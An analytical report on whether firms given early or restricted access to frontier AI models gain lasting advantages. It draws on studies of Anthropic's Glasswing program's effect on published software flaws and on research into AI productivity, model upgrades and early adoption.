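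Much of the difference between 120% and 40% probably comes from timing. Mosk ended the second comparison in May because some of the 26 firms may have joined in the June expansion. That leaves only two months after the launch, when the effect measured against the Chinese firms was also still small. The event study's estimates for those months, 0.24 and 0.52, average 0.38, close to the second comparison's 0.339. The baselines differ, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but their closeness suggests that changing the comparison group matters less than shortening the window.

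The comparison also has to account for public models, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February and the 26 firms could use it while the Chinese firms could not. When Mosk allowed for a separate jump at the Glasswing firms from February, the remaining Mythos effect was 0.486, or about 63%. This may be too low, because the launch partners were already using Mythos in March and the regression counts that month's gain as an effect of Opus 4.6. By either method, the estimated effect of early access is roughly 40% to 60% more published flaws, beyond the effect of public models.

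Another problem with the second comparison is that some of the 26 firms may have had Mythos too, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names one of them, Cloudflare, as a partner that had found 2,000 bugs. Cloudflare published no flaws in April or May, so it can't have moved the estimate much, but other firms in the group may be among the 40 or so unnamed organizations. Oracle's published flaws rose from 28 a month before the launch to 67 in April and May and then to 719 over the summer. Anthropic said in the same update that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster, but not whether it was a partner.

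The longer window has the opposite problem, because it includes the months after Fable 5 went on general sale, and the Chinese firms could not buy that model either. By September the headline comparison was therefore partly measuring the value of being Anthropic's customer at all. That value matters for export controls, but an American firm excluded from a preview loses far less.

### Repairs and attacks

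Finding more flaws helps only if someone fixes them. Mosk looked at flaws that the Zero Day Initiative, a program that buys flaws from researchers, had reported to software makers. The Glasswing firms took no longer to fix these than before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributors still took a median of one day to pass fixes on to users.

These figures cover only flaws that someone fixed and published. Anthropic reported in its May update that the partners had found more than 10,000 severe flaws in the first month, most of them still secret. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 additional published flaws a month across all thirteen firms. Anthropic was also scanning open-source projects itself. By the time of that update, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 severe flaws it had reported, and some had asked it to slow down. Slow repair may well be limiting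 publication, in which case the number of published flaws understates how much access increased discovery.

The share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that were zero-days, meaning attackers were already using them when they became public, fell by about 70% relative to the Chinese firms and about 60% relative to the large non-Chinese ones. But the number of exploited flaws did not change. The share can fall without anyone being safer if firms publish more flaws. For example, if a firm publishes 100 flaws one year and 200 the next, and attackers use two each year, the share halves. Mosk accepts this explanation and calls the decline suggestive. The counts are also small, about four zero-days a month across the thirteen firms, so even a large real improvement would be hard to see in six months.

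A head start might prevent attacks later on, since attackers probably developed most of the spring and summer zero-days before the launch. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) is a game-theoretic model of AI release that uses Glasswing as its example. In the model, the developer's best choice is to give defenders about 168 days of exclusive access, which lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. This result is theoretical and depends on the assumed cost of delay. For comparison, Fable 5 first appeared 63 days after Glasswing's launch, though with safeguards against hacking.

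### The outside researchers

Many large software makers pay bug bounties to outsiders who report flaws. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers and teams month by month from January 2025 to September 2026. All had been credited with at least one flaw in 2024, and none worked for a Glasswing firm. Mosk measured each researcher's exposure as the share of their 2024 finds that were in the thirteen firms' code. This share averaged 14%, but it was more than half for 981 researchers.

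After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on the thirteen firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than one who had never worked on it. The same researcher reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other non-Chinese companies. The chance of reporting anything in a given month did not change, so these researchers don't appear to have left the market. The absolute loss is small because most outside researchers report few flaws. For the 981 most exposed, it is about one fewer Glasswing flaw per person every two years.

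Mosk attributes this to the firms' own teams finding the flaws first with Mythos. That may not be the full explanation, because the exposed researchers' advantage in the thirteen firms' code was already shrinking during 2025. This regression also includes only researchers with reported flaws in that code since January 2025, about 530 of the 7,237. Some of the less exposed researchers in that group had recently started working on the firms' code, so the gap between the two groups may overstate the launch's effect.

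The number of flaws in Glasswing products found only by newcomers, meaning people with no credited flaws in 2024, quadrupled. Established researchers may have been losing out to these newcomers, many of whom perhaps used public AI tools, as much as to the firms' security teams. Mosk observed credited flaws but not payments, so the effect on established researchers' income is unknown.

If Mosk's explanation is right, excluded firms benefited from Glasswing because people who used to search Google's or Microsoft's code began searching theirs and reporting flaws for them to fix. This kind of spillover is unusual because it depends on skilled outsiders who can move from one company's product to another's, which accountants or loan officers, for example, are much less able to do.

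### Other counts of Glasswing and Daybreak

According to Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026), major organizations published about 1,500 high- and critical-severity flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the highest month before Mythos. This confirms the size and timing of the surge, but without a comparison group, it can't show how much of the surge came from restricted access.

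Other evidence suggests that the surge went well beyond the approved firms. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, puts published flaws at 2.3 times their 2025 level, with increases at most of the large organizations that issue identifiers. Only 2.4% to 2.8% of the records in each quarter of 2026 name an AI system as the finder, which probably reflects how people fill in the credits more than how much AI they use. The typical time to fix a flaw reported through the Zero Day Initiative has been between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016, which fits Mosk's finding on repairs.

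The harshest assessment comes from VulnCheck, a security company that tracks which flaws attackers use. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and attackers had used two of them. Only 217 of the 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger were marked as fixed. But according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the ledger covers only the open-source flaws that Anthropic reports itself. It omits flaws that Microsoft or Cisco finds in its own products and quietly fixes. VulnCheck's count is therefore good evidence that volunteers can't keep up with the reports, but it is only weak evidence about the thirteen firms. For Google, VulnCheck itself found that disclosures in Chrome had risen by 563%.

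Anthropic's own figure is much higher. In October, according to The Hacker News, it announced that Glasswing had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, based on a survey of some of the partners, and that the real total was probably five times higher. Mosk's estimate implies fewer than 3,000 additional published flaws over six months. The two numbers are compatible because Anthropic's covers many more organizations and includes flaws that nobody has to publish, such as Cloudflare's 2,000 bugs in its own systems. Outsiders can check only the published flaws.

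There seems to be no study like Mosk's for Daybreak, OpenAI's consortium. *SoK* reports that developers had to undo 0.53% of the fixes made by OpenAI's Defense Factory, a system that automatically repairs partners' software. This measures the quality of the fixes but doesn't show whether partners repair more than other firms do. If some of the thirteen firms in Mosk's study also used OpenAI's restricted model through Daybreak, the estimates for the later months include its effect.

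### From published flaws to business results

Anthropic chose partners whose software matters most, and these companies also have some of the best security teams in the world. Google, for example, had its own AI for finding and repairing flaws before Glasswing began. Difference-in-differences removes constant differences between firms, but it can't correct for some firms being better able to benefit from any new AI tool. A medium-sized company on a future government list, with two security engineers and no usage credits, should expect an effect smaller than 40%.

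The outcome measured, published flaws, is also far from productivity in the ordinary sense. A published flaw brings in no revenue, and it creates work for the company's engineers and for customers who have to install the fix. JPMorganChase, the only bank among the thirteen, had no published flaws throughout the period because banks mostly write software for themselves, so Mosk's data contain nothing about the only partner whose main business is not technology. The only evidence of a direct financial benefit is an anecdote in Anthropic's May update that Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million wire transfer.

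The value of security work, unlike that of most other work, depends on what attackers do. Finding a flaw is worth something only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used it. If attackers get models as good as Mythos, approved firms may have to find twice as many flaws to stay as safe as they were. An excluded firm can also become less safe even if its own security work is as good as before, because attackers may switch to its products when Microsoft's become harder to break. Mosk found no sign that attacks on the thirteen firms fell, so this shift probably hadn't begun by the autumn. Contract writing and product design have no attacker to offset the gain from a better model, so the effect on a firm's output should be easier to see.

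## How much a better model raises a firm's output

If a better model only speeds up existing work, an approved firm probably produces only about 1% more than a similar excluded firm while it has the better model. The gap can be much larger where the better model does something the older one could not. Nobody seems to have measured how a better model affects a whole firm's sales, so the 1% figure is calculated from experiments on workers, evidence from developers who suddenly lost a model, and studies that follow software from first code to finished product.

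Most published gains from AI are far larger than 1%, mainly for two reasons. Researchers usually compare workers who have AI with workers who have none, but an excluded firm still has AI, so its disadvantage is only the difference between two models. They also usually time a single task, and a firm that finishes one task faster does not sell proportionally more.

### AI compared with no AI

The best-known early experiments, both from 2023, tested ChatGPT on professional writing (Noy and Zhang) and an AI assistant for call-center workers (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond). Daron Acemoglu used these results to estimate an average gain of 27% in his 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. Cui and colleagues then ran field experiments with nearly 5,000 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and an electronics manufacturer. Those who got an AI coding assistant finished roughly 25% more tasks, and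 junior staff gained most, according to Mosk's summary.

Results for whole businesses are less consistent. In the United States, startups whose tasks were more exposed to generative AI became more productive and grew faster after ChatGPT appeared, according to an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (2026). In Kenya, a randomized trial of a GPT-4 assistant that small-business owners used through WhatsApp found no clear average effect on their businesses. A large online retail platform tested generative AI in seven parts of its business in 2023 and 2024. Sales did not detectably change in some parts and rose by as much as 16.3% in others, depending on how much the AI added to what the company was already doing. A firm excluded from a restricted model already has a good public one, so the restricted model would probably add less than those experiments suggest.

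Knowing where to use a model also matters. *Mapping AI into Production* describes an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, in which those shown how other firms had reorganized their work around AI found 44% more uses for it. Access did not cause the difference, because all 515 received credits, frontier models and technical training, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. An approved firm that uses its model for a few obvious jobs could well gain less than an excluded firm that has reorganized around a public model.

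### Experiments that vary the model

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) isolated the effect of a better model by having 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks with one of 13 models or with none. Translators finished 12.3% faster for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train their model. The gains were four times larger for less skilled translators, so a firm with many junior staff may lose more from being denied better models than a firm of experts.

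*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, a second paper by Merali (2025), repeated the design with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. The tasks came from their own professions, such as revising a financial report or analyzing a trial of two product versions, and took about 26 minutes on average. Access to one of the 13 models raised base earnings per minute by 81%, which measures speed because base pay per task was fixed. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%.

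The 8% could overstate the difference between two models. Merali treated people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, so part of the gain from having AI at all may be counted in the yearly trend. The 8% could also be too low for today's tools, because participants had only a simple chat window. On tasks that involved several steps in other software, such as making slides, the yearly saving was 4.8% and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

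At Merali's rate, if an approved firm's model is *m* months ahead, its workers need 0.92 to the power of *m*/12 times as much time as workers at an excluded firm. A four-month lead saves 2.7% of the time, and a seven-month lead saves 4.7%. These savings are small compared with the 81% gain in speed from having AI at all.

Better models did not improve the quality of the assisted workers' output. Experts graded the work on a seven-point scale. On analytical tasks, people without AI averaged 3.52 and people with AI averaged about 4.35, whichever model they had. The strongest models scored more than 6 when working alone, so people who edited their answers made them worse. If that happens in real firms, an approved firm gains speed but no quality as long as its staff rework everything the model produces. It could gain both by accepting more of the model's work unchanged, at the risk of missing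 mistakes.

A better model may not raise output on some office work. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested models on open-ended business problems. Fable 5 scored 88.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model from February, scored 88.4%. An excluded firm that used models mainly for such problems would have lost nothing measurable in June.

### When users lose a model

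The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 resembles tiered access more closely than any experiment does. Fable 5's users had to fall back on the best remaining model, Claude Opus 4.8, as an excluded firm would. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 of them on the code-hosting site GitHub and compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

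Hua measured the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that developers merged into the project within seven days. The share was 1.4 percentage points higher when the same people had Fable 5 (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Yet Fable 5 scored 10.8 points higher than Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks.

The merge rate is a poor measure of productivity, though. Developers in the group were already merging about 93% of their pull requests before Fable 5 came out, which left little room for improvement. In a sample Hua checked, 95% of pull requests were merged by the person who wrote them. And a developer who finishes a change in half the time may have the same merge rate as before. The number of pull requests is a better measure, and it didn't fall during the suspension. The group opened 4.8 a day per person before Fable 5's release, 5.0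 during the suspension and 5.2 afterward. But Hua had no reliable comparison group for these counts.

Hua compared developers who switched to newer Claude models with developers who didn't, across six ordinary upgrades. Those who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests a week, with a confidence interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. The newer models probably didn't raise the number of merged pull requests by much more than 10%, but a gain of 1% or even 5% would be too small to detect in these data.

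The developers' choices also suggest a modest difference. In the three days when Fable 5 was first available, 82% of the group's pull requests named it, compared with 27% after it returned in July. Some of the early use was probably curiosity, and the stricter classifier may have put some people off later. Still, most of these developers apparently didn't find the model worth the trouble or the higher price for everyday work.

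Hua suggests that developers mostly hand over work the older model can already do. In an Anthropic survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers, more than half said they could fully delegate only 0% to 20% of their work. After upgrades, pull request descriptions did not get longer and the share of new features did not rise, so developers don't seem to have given the new models harder jobs. If Hua is right, the benefit of a restricted model may grow as people learn to trust it with more difficult work, but a 13-day preview is too short for that to happen.

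Italy's ban on ChatGPT in April 2023 tells less about tiers, because it removed a single chatbot while GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard remained available. Many users also got around it with virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. The estimates of its effect on programmers conflict:

- Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found that the output of Italian developers fell by about half for two business days and then recovered. They had data on just over 8,000 developers.
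- Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaced that paper with one covering more than 36,000 people. Experienced developers showed no overall change, though they did somewhat less routine work. Less experienced ones were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days.
- *Beyond Code* (2025) put the immediate fall in developers' productivity at 8.7%.

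These results are too unstable to support an estimate of how much firms lose from exclusion. They suggest that studying the loss of one tool for a few days mostly measures disruption and workarounds. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study, followed knowledge workers who went without language models for four days. They noticed gaps in how they worked, but the study did not set out to measure output.

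The only firm-level estimate from the ban concerns share prices. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that shares of Italian firms more exposed to the technology did about 9% worse during the ban than those of less exposed firms. That gap is too large to be the value of output lost in a few weeks, since a firm valued at 15 times its annual profit earns only about 0.6% of its market value in a month. Investors must have expected longer restrictions, or something else happened to those firms. The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, measures financial analysts' work and finds that those in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts covering the same companies.

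### From faster work to finished products

Even when a better model speeds up a task, the rest of the firm has to keep pace. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company paid for AI tools without limiting their use, so its gains are probably higher than most firms could expect.

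Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's pull requests after they started using AI with the change among coworkers over the same months, and attributed a 46% increase to AI. About 12% came when a developer started using the tools, and the rest built up with use. Two stricter methods gave increases of about 14% to 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level.

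Three new Claude models came out during the study, and AI users did not pull ahead of non-users after any of them. This is weak evidence that better models don't help, because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release, and the method can't detect a benefit that reached everyone in the same month.

The evidence on code review is stronger. The company was producing code faster than people could read it. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Automated reviewers took over much of the checking, and the share of changes that developers later undid didn't rise.

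Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that the effect of AI tools on developers' output shrank at nearly every stage of production. They matched more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI. Developers who used every type of AI tool wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code, made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes), opened 2.5 times as many pull requests, worked on 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases (versions ready for users). The 30% rise in releases was about one sixth of the 180% rise in commits.

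Demirer and colleagues do find a benefit from better models. Among the first adopters of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the effect on commits rose sharply when Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. The researchers attribute the rise to the model rather than to users' practice with the tool. But their comparison group comes from a year earlier, so the rise could include the effects of anything else that changed for developers in late 2025. The finding can also be reconciled with Hua's, because commits come early in software development, where AI has its largest effects, and much of a gain there may disappear before the work is finished.

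To explain the losses, Demirer and colleagues treat each stage as a combination of the previous stage's output and human effort. If output at one stage rises by a factor of *A* and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage rises by a factor of

*G* = [*θA*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + (1 − *θ*)]<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>

Here *θ* is how much the next stage depends on the previous one, which they estimate at 0.75. The exponent *ρ* depends on how easily extra material from the previous stage can replace human effort. Their estimate implies *ρ* = −3, so extra material replaces human effort poorly. A 15% increase at one stage then becomes a 10% increase at the next, and a doubling becomes a 43% increase. Even an unlimited increase adds at most 59%, because someone still has to check and combine the work.

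Approved and excluded firms both already have AI, so their early stages have sped up. If commits are already 2.8 times what they were and the next stage has stayed the same, the formula implies that another 15% more commits raises output there by only 1.4%. A better model that only writes more code would therefore add very little to either firm's output. But newer tools increasingly help with later stages too, and when Demirer and colleagues applied the formula to AI agents, it underpredicted output at several of those stages.

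More releases don't necessarily bring more sales, either. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 in April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The additional apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them. An individual company could still win users from its competitors, but one sixth seems a high estimate of how much extra code turns into sales.

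### Calculating the gap

These findings can be combined into a rough estimate:

productivity gap ≈ share of work affected × extra time saved on it × share of the gain that reaches sold output

Suppose that a restricted model helps with 40% of a firm's work and saves 15% more time on it than the best public model. If one sixth of this gain reaches sold output, the gap is

0.40 × 0.15 × 1/6 = 0.01, or 1%.

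All three inputs are uncertain, and changing them moves the result considerably.

| Case | Work affected | Extra time saved | Share reaching sales | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 40% | 15% | 1/6 | 1.0% |
| Less work affected | 20% | 15% | 1/6 | 0.5% |
| Most work affected | 80% | 15% | 1/6 | 2.0% |
| Four-month lead at Merali's rate | 40% | 2.7% | 1/6 | 0.2% |
| Twice the time saved | 40% | 30% | 1/6 | 2.0% |
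| More of the gain reaches sales | 40% | 15% | 1/4 | 1.5% |
| All of the gain reaches sales | 40% | 15% | All | 6.0% |
| High values throughout | 80% | 30% | 1/2 | 12.0% |

Acemoglu used an estimate that AI could affect 19.9% of tasks in the US economy, which is close to the share in the second case. The share in a software company would be much higher. The 15% saving is generous, since it would take nearly two years of progress in models at Merali's rate. A tier gap of a few months would give a saving of only 3% to 5%, which lowers the result in the starting example to between 0.2% and 0.3%.

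The one-sixth figure depends on how the increases in releases and commits are compared. Dividing a 30% increase in releases by a 180% increase in commits gives one sixth. On a logarithmic scale, which suits small gains better, the share is about a quarter (ln 1.3 ÷ ln 2.8). But the formula from Demirer and colleagues suggests a much smaller share for firms that already use AI heavily, unless the new model also helps with the later stages.

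Using the wrong comparison changes the answer far more. Merali multiplies the 19.9% of tasks by a 175% gain on each and by labor's 57% share of costs, and gets about 20% higher US productivity over the next decade. This estimate compares an economy that uses AI, including five more years of progress, with one that uses none. Replacing the 175% with the gain from one year of model progress, about 9%, gives 1%. Neither calculation allows for bottlenecks such as code review. A company that took the 20% as its loss from being left off an access list would overstate that loss at least twentyfold.

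A lead also has to last for the gap to amount to much. For a company with $1 billion in annual sales, a 1% gap is worth $10 million over a year and about $360,000 over the 13 days of the GPT-5.6 Sol preview. The smaller amount would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in two-week sales.

The price of the model reduces these gains. At the company He and colleagues studied, developers used an average of $856 worth of Claude Code a month by April 2026. A model that costs twice as much per token would add another $856 if it used the same number of tokens. If a developer costs the firm $15,000 a month in total, the better model would have to save almost 6% of their time to cover that extra cost. This matters when the restricted model is more expensive, which was true of Mythos Preview but is not true of Mythos 5.2.

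### Tasks that were impossible before

These calculations all assume that both firms do the same work and one does it faster. They don't apply when the excluded firm cannot do a task at all, because there is no time saving to multiply. Suppose an approved firm uses the restricted model to offer a service that no public model can deliver, and this service brings in 5% of its sales. If nothing else limits the service, the gap is 5% from the start, five times the gap in the starting example, even though the model doesn't help with the other 95% of the business.

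Finding software flaws may be such a case. Even Mosk's lower estimate for the Glasswing firms, about 40% more published flaws, is far larger than the effects experiments with better models have found for ordinary work.

Small improvements in reliability can produce such a jump when a task has many steps. If any mistake ruins the result, a model that completes each step correctly 95% of the time finishes a 32-step task in 19% of attempts (0.95<sup>32</sup>), while one that does so 98% of the time finishes it in 52%. In the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview 22. Although its average was only moderately higher, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had nobody defending it, so a real attack would be harder.

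Something similar could happen in business if a restricted model worked well enough that people no longer had to check its work. Demirer and colleagues show that an improvement of a given size raises final output more if it comes at a later stage, because fewer human bottlenecks remain after it. At the company He and colleagues studied, a model that only wrote more code would leave more of it waiting for review, while one that could safely replace the reviewers could let much of the code that developers can already write quickly reach customers. So a firm left off a list may lose more output from a small gap in how reliably models check work than from a large gap in how fast they produce it.

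## Whether an early start lasts after access opens

When a restricted model goes on general sale, approved firms probably lose most of their edge within months, because most of it came from the model, which everyone can now buy. They keep only what they built while they were ahead, such as skills, products and customers. After a lead of a few months, the remaining advantage is probably small, except at firms that won customers who rarely leave or that also get the next model early.

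Nobody seems to have followed the firms on an access list after the list ended. The best available evidence comes from firms that chose to start using AI early, which is not the same as getting permission early.

### How a lead could outlast the restriction

Staff get better at using AI with practice. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, most of AI's effect on the number of pull requests built up with use. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) model how this kind of learning affects competition between AI suppliers. In their model, a company that builds a product on one supplier's AI learns how that AI behaves, so it can adapt the same supplier's next model more cheaply than a rival's and tends to stay with that supplier. It is less likely to stay if its experience carries over to other suppliers' models.

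Experience that carries over from one model to the next helps firms left off an access list. A company that spent the spring working with Claude Opus 4.6 already knew much of what it needed to use Fable 5. Approved firms are ahead of it only in knowing what Fable 5 can do that Opus 4.6 couldn't.

When rivals get the same model, a firm that has already rebuilt its procedures around it also keeps those procedures and its records of the model's mistakes. The rivals then have to rebuild their own procedures, and spending more money can speed that up only to a point.

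The customers a firm wins during early access may be its most lasting gain. Suppose a payroll-software company uses a restricted model to add a feature that its competitors can't match for three months, and some of the competitors' clients switch to the company. Moving payroll data is tedious, so most of those clients will stay, and keep paying, after the competitors have copied the feature.

Reinvested profit matters much less. At a company with $1 billion in annual sales, a 1% edge over three months is worth $2.5 million. Even if all of that were profit and the company reinvested it at a 15% annual return, the extra income would be $375,000 a year, less than 0.04% of sales.

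### What erodes a lead

A rival doesn't have to repeat the early firm's experiments if it can copy the results. The startups that saw how other firms had reorganized their work, for example, found more uses for AI than those that didn't. People also take what they know to their next employer. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used records from companies that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organizations, and found that the youngest workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm. Young workers also change jobs more often than older ones, so the people most likely to leave probably hold a good part of a firm's practical knowledge of AI.

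Starting late also has advantages. The price of AI of a given ability falls so fast that a late starter pays much less for what the early firm had. The late starter also avoids building around an AI model that will soon be out of date. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) analyzes this risk with a simple economic model in which a firm's surplus from AI is proportional to its skill multiplied by the quality of the AI it runs. A firm that installs AI now gains skill by using it, but its system captures only part of later progress because upgrading means redoing some of the work.

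Suppose the current AI has a quality of 100 and its successor 150. The approved firm installs the current one, and experience raises its skill from 1 to 1.2. If its existing system gains 30% of the improvement, the firm is in effect using AI of quality 115, and its surplus is 1.2 × 115 = 138. An excluded firm that installs the successor from scratch, with a skill of 1, gets 1 × 150 = 150. The approved firm stays ahead only if its existing system gains more than half of the improvement.

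Tewari concludes that firms should often run a cheap trial before committing. If the approved firm had only run a trial and learned half as much, it would have a skill of 1.1 and get 165 from the successor. Tewari is an investor and offers no data. His model also leaves out competition, so it can't be used to estimate how much customers or market share would change the answer. But restricted models go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview.

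*Democratizing Generative AI for Sustainable Competitive Advantage* (2026), a conceptual paper, argues that once every firm can buy the tools, advantage depends on how well employees use them. If so, access lists matter mainly while they last, and an excluded firm could later overtake an approved one if its employees use the tools better.

### Firms that invested in AI early

The longest study of early investment is *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024). It measured a firm's AI investment by the share of its employees with AI skills, using 535 million people's job histories and 180 million job postings. It then compared the growth in that share at US public companies between 2010 and 2018 with the companies' own growth. A firm whose AI investment rose by one standard deviation more than another's had 19.5% more growth in sales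 (a little over 2% a year), 18.1% more in employment and 22.3% more in market value.

The growth came two to three years after the investment, mostly from new products. Sales per worker and overall productivity did not rise. Firms that later invested heavily had not been growing faster beforehand. Some firms had long hired from universities strong in AI research, which made AI specialists easier for them to find when demand took off. Babina and colleagues' estimates based on this hiring advantage also suggested that AI investment led to growth.

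These results show that sustained investment pays off, but not that a short head start does. If growth follows investment after a fixed delay, a firm that makes the same investment three months later gets the same growth three months later. While both firms are growing, the later firm's sales are about 0.6% behind (a quarter of one year's extra growth), and it catches up after the early firm's growth levels off. Also, AI systems in the 2010s were built by a firm's own specialists, which makes them harder to copy than a subscription to someone else's model.

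Other studies disagree about whether early adopters become more productive. *AI, Productivity, Innovation* (Acharya, Shao and Xu, 2026) covered 2,600 patenting US companies from 2011 to 2021 and estimated that AI raised productivity by 8.87% at adopters and lowered it by 0.7% at other firms. If that is right, late firms miss a gain but are hardly worse off than before. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (Zeng, Wang and Sun, 2025) studied Chinese listed firms from 2016 to 2022 and found that AI helped mainly in fields where the technology had matured. Adopting it in fields that were either not yet ready or already obsolete brought limited benefits. The paper also cites US census data in which productivity fell by 2% after firms adopted AI.

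An early start can be expensive. *The Innovation Tax* (2026) estimates that adopting generative AI cut the average US bank's return on equity by 4.28 percentage points. That seems too large to be the cost of AI alone, since US banks typically earn only about 10% to 12% on equity. Some decline is plausible, though, because banks pay for chips, data scientists and consultants well before they see any benefit.

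In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About nine in ten said that AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. If that gain came evenly, three months of it would be about 0.12%. That figure covers the gain from all AI, not just from a slightly better model.

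*Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2024) scored companies' exposure to generative AI by how much of their employees' work it could help with. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, shares of the most exposed companies outperformed those of the least exposed by 0.44% a day, or about 4.5% in total. The effect was larger at companies with more data of their own. Every company got ChatGPT on the same day, so the 4.5% reflects how much investors valued being well suited to AI and doesn't measure the value of getting access first.

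### Whether late starters catch up

Chatterji and colleagues found that usage among ChatGPT Enterprise customers sped up in early 2026 at the same time for firms that had joined at different dates. This is some evidence that starting early matters less than the tools do, because older customers should have sped up first if experience were the main cause. The researchers all worked for OpenAI as employees or paid contractors, and they measured how much firms used the product, which may not track how much they benefited.

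Later OpenAI figures instead show a widening gap. *The gap is widening between corporate AI adopters and laggards* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that the top tenth of OpenAI's business customers generated 2.6 times as much AI output per user as the median firm in January 2026, and 8.3 times as much by June. These firms could mostly buy the same models, so a wide gap in use can open even without a list restricting access. Some of the gap may just reflect a shift to coding agents, which produce far more text than chats do. Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, expects the laggards to catch up, as they did with the internet.

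Firms have been slow to catch up with the leaders on other technologies. *The Best versus the Rest*, an OECD working paper from before generative AI, found that the world's most productive firms kept getting more productive while the others fell further behind. Differences in capital and price markups did not explain the gap. It grew much more in industries where governments had done least to open markets to competition, which suggests that barriers to competition slow the spread of good methods. An access list might also be such a barrier, although one that lasts weeks is much weaker than rules that keep competitors out for years.

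A lead in one technology can also help with the next. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) estimates that adopting remote work made firms more likely to adopt generative AI later, partly by changing whom they hired. In an Atlanta Fed talk, *The Economic Value of Generative AI* (2026), Schubert reported that among firms that could benefit equally from AI, those with more technical staff, more managers and more complex jobs were more likely to use it. He thinks leading firms may therefore pull further ahead. In both cases, the lasting advantage comes from what a firm was like before the new tool arrived, and getting the tool three months earlier would add little to it.

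Mosk's data on published software flaws come closest to a direct test of late access. Mosk estimated the effect of Glasswing's June expansion on the 26 large non-Chinese firms, some of which may have joined then. Their published flaws rose by about 34% relative to Chinese and Russian firms, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the same regression, the thirteen original partners' flaws rose by about 118%. The possible latecomers had not caught up by September, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how many of them had Mythos. Since the Chinese and Russian firms never got access, we can't tell from Mosk's main comparison what happens to a lead once everyone has the model.

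Early access brings a more lasting benefit in security than in most work because a repaired flaw stays repaired. The original partners keep that benefit whatever their rivals do later. Writing reports faster in May, by contrast, gives a firm no similar benefit in September.

### Who uses AI, and who would have anyway

Large firms use AI more than small ones. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) averaged six rounds of the US Census Bureau's business survey up to October 4. On average, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees had used AI in the previous two weeks, compared with 33.5% of firms with 100 to 249 employees and between 21% and 24% in every size group below 50. A Census Bureau report in May had put the share for the largest group at 37%.

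Estimates of AI use across all firms vary widely because researchers count it differently. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared three surveys from late 2025. In one, 18% of firms used AI, and in another, the firms that used it employed 78% of workers. The Census Bureau's survey gives a two-person shop the same weight as a large bank. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) found that more than half of businesses were paying for AI by September, but its data come from Ramp, a corporate-card company whose customers probably aren't typical.

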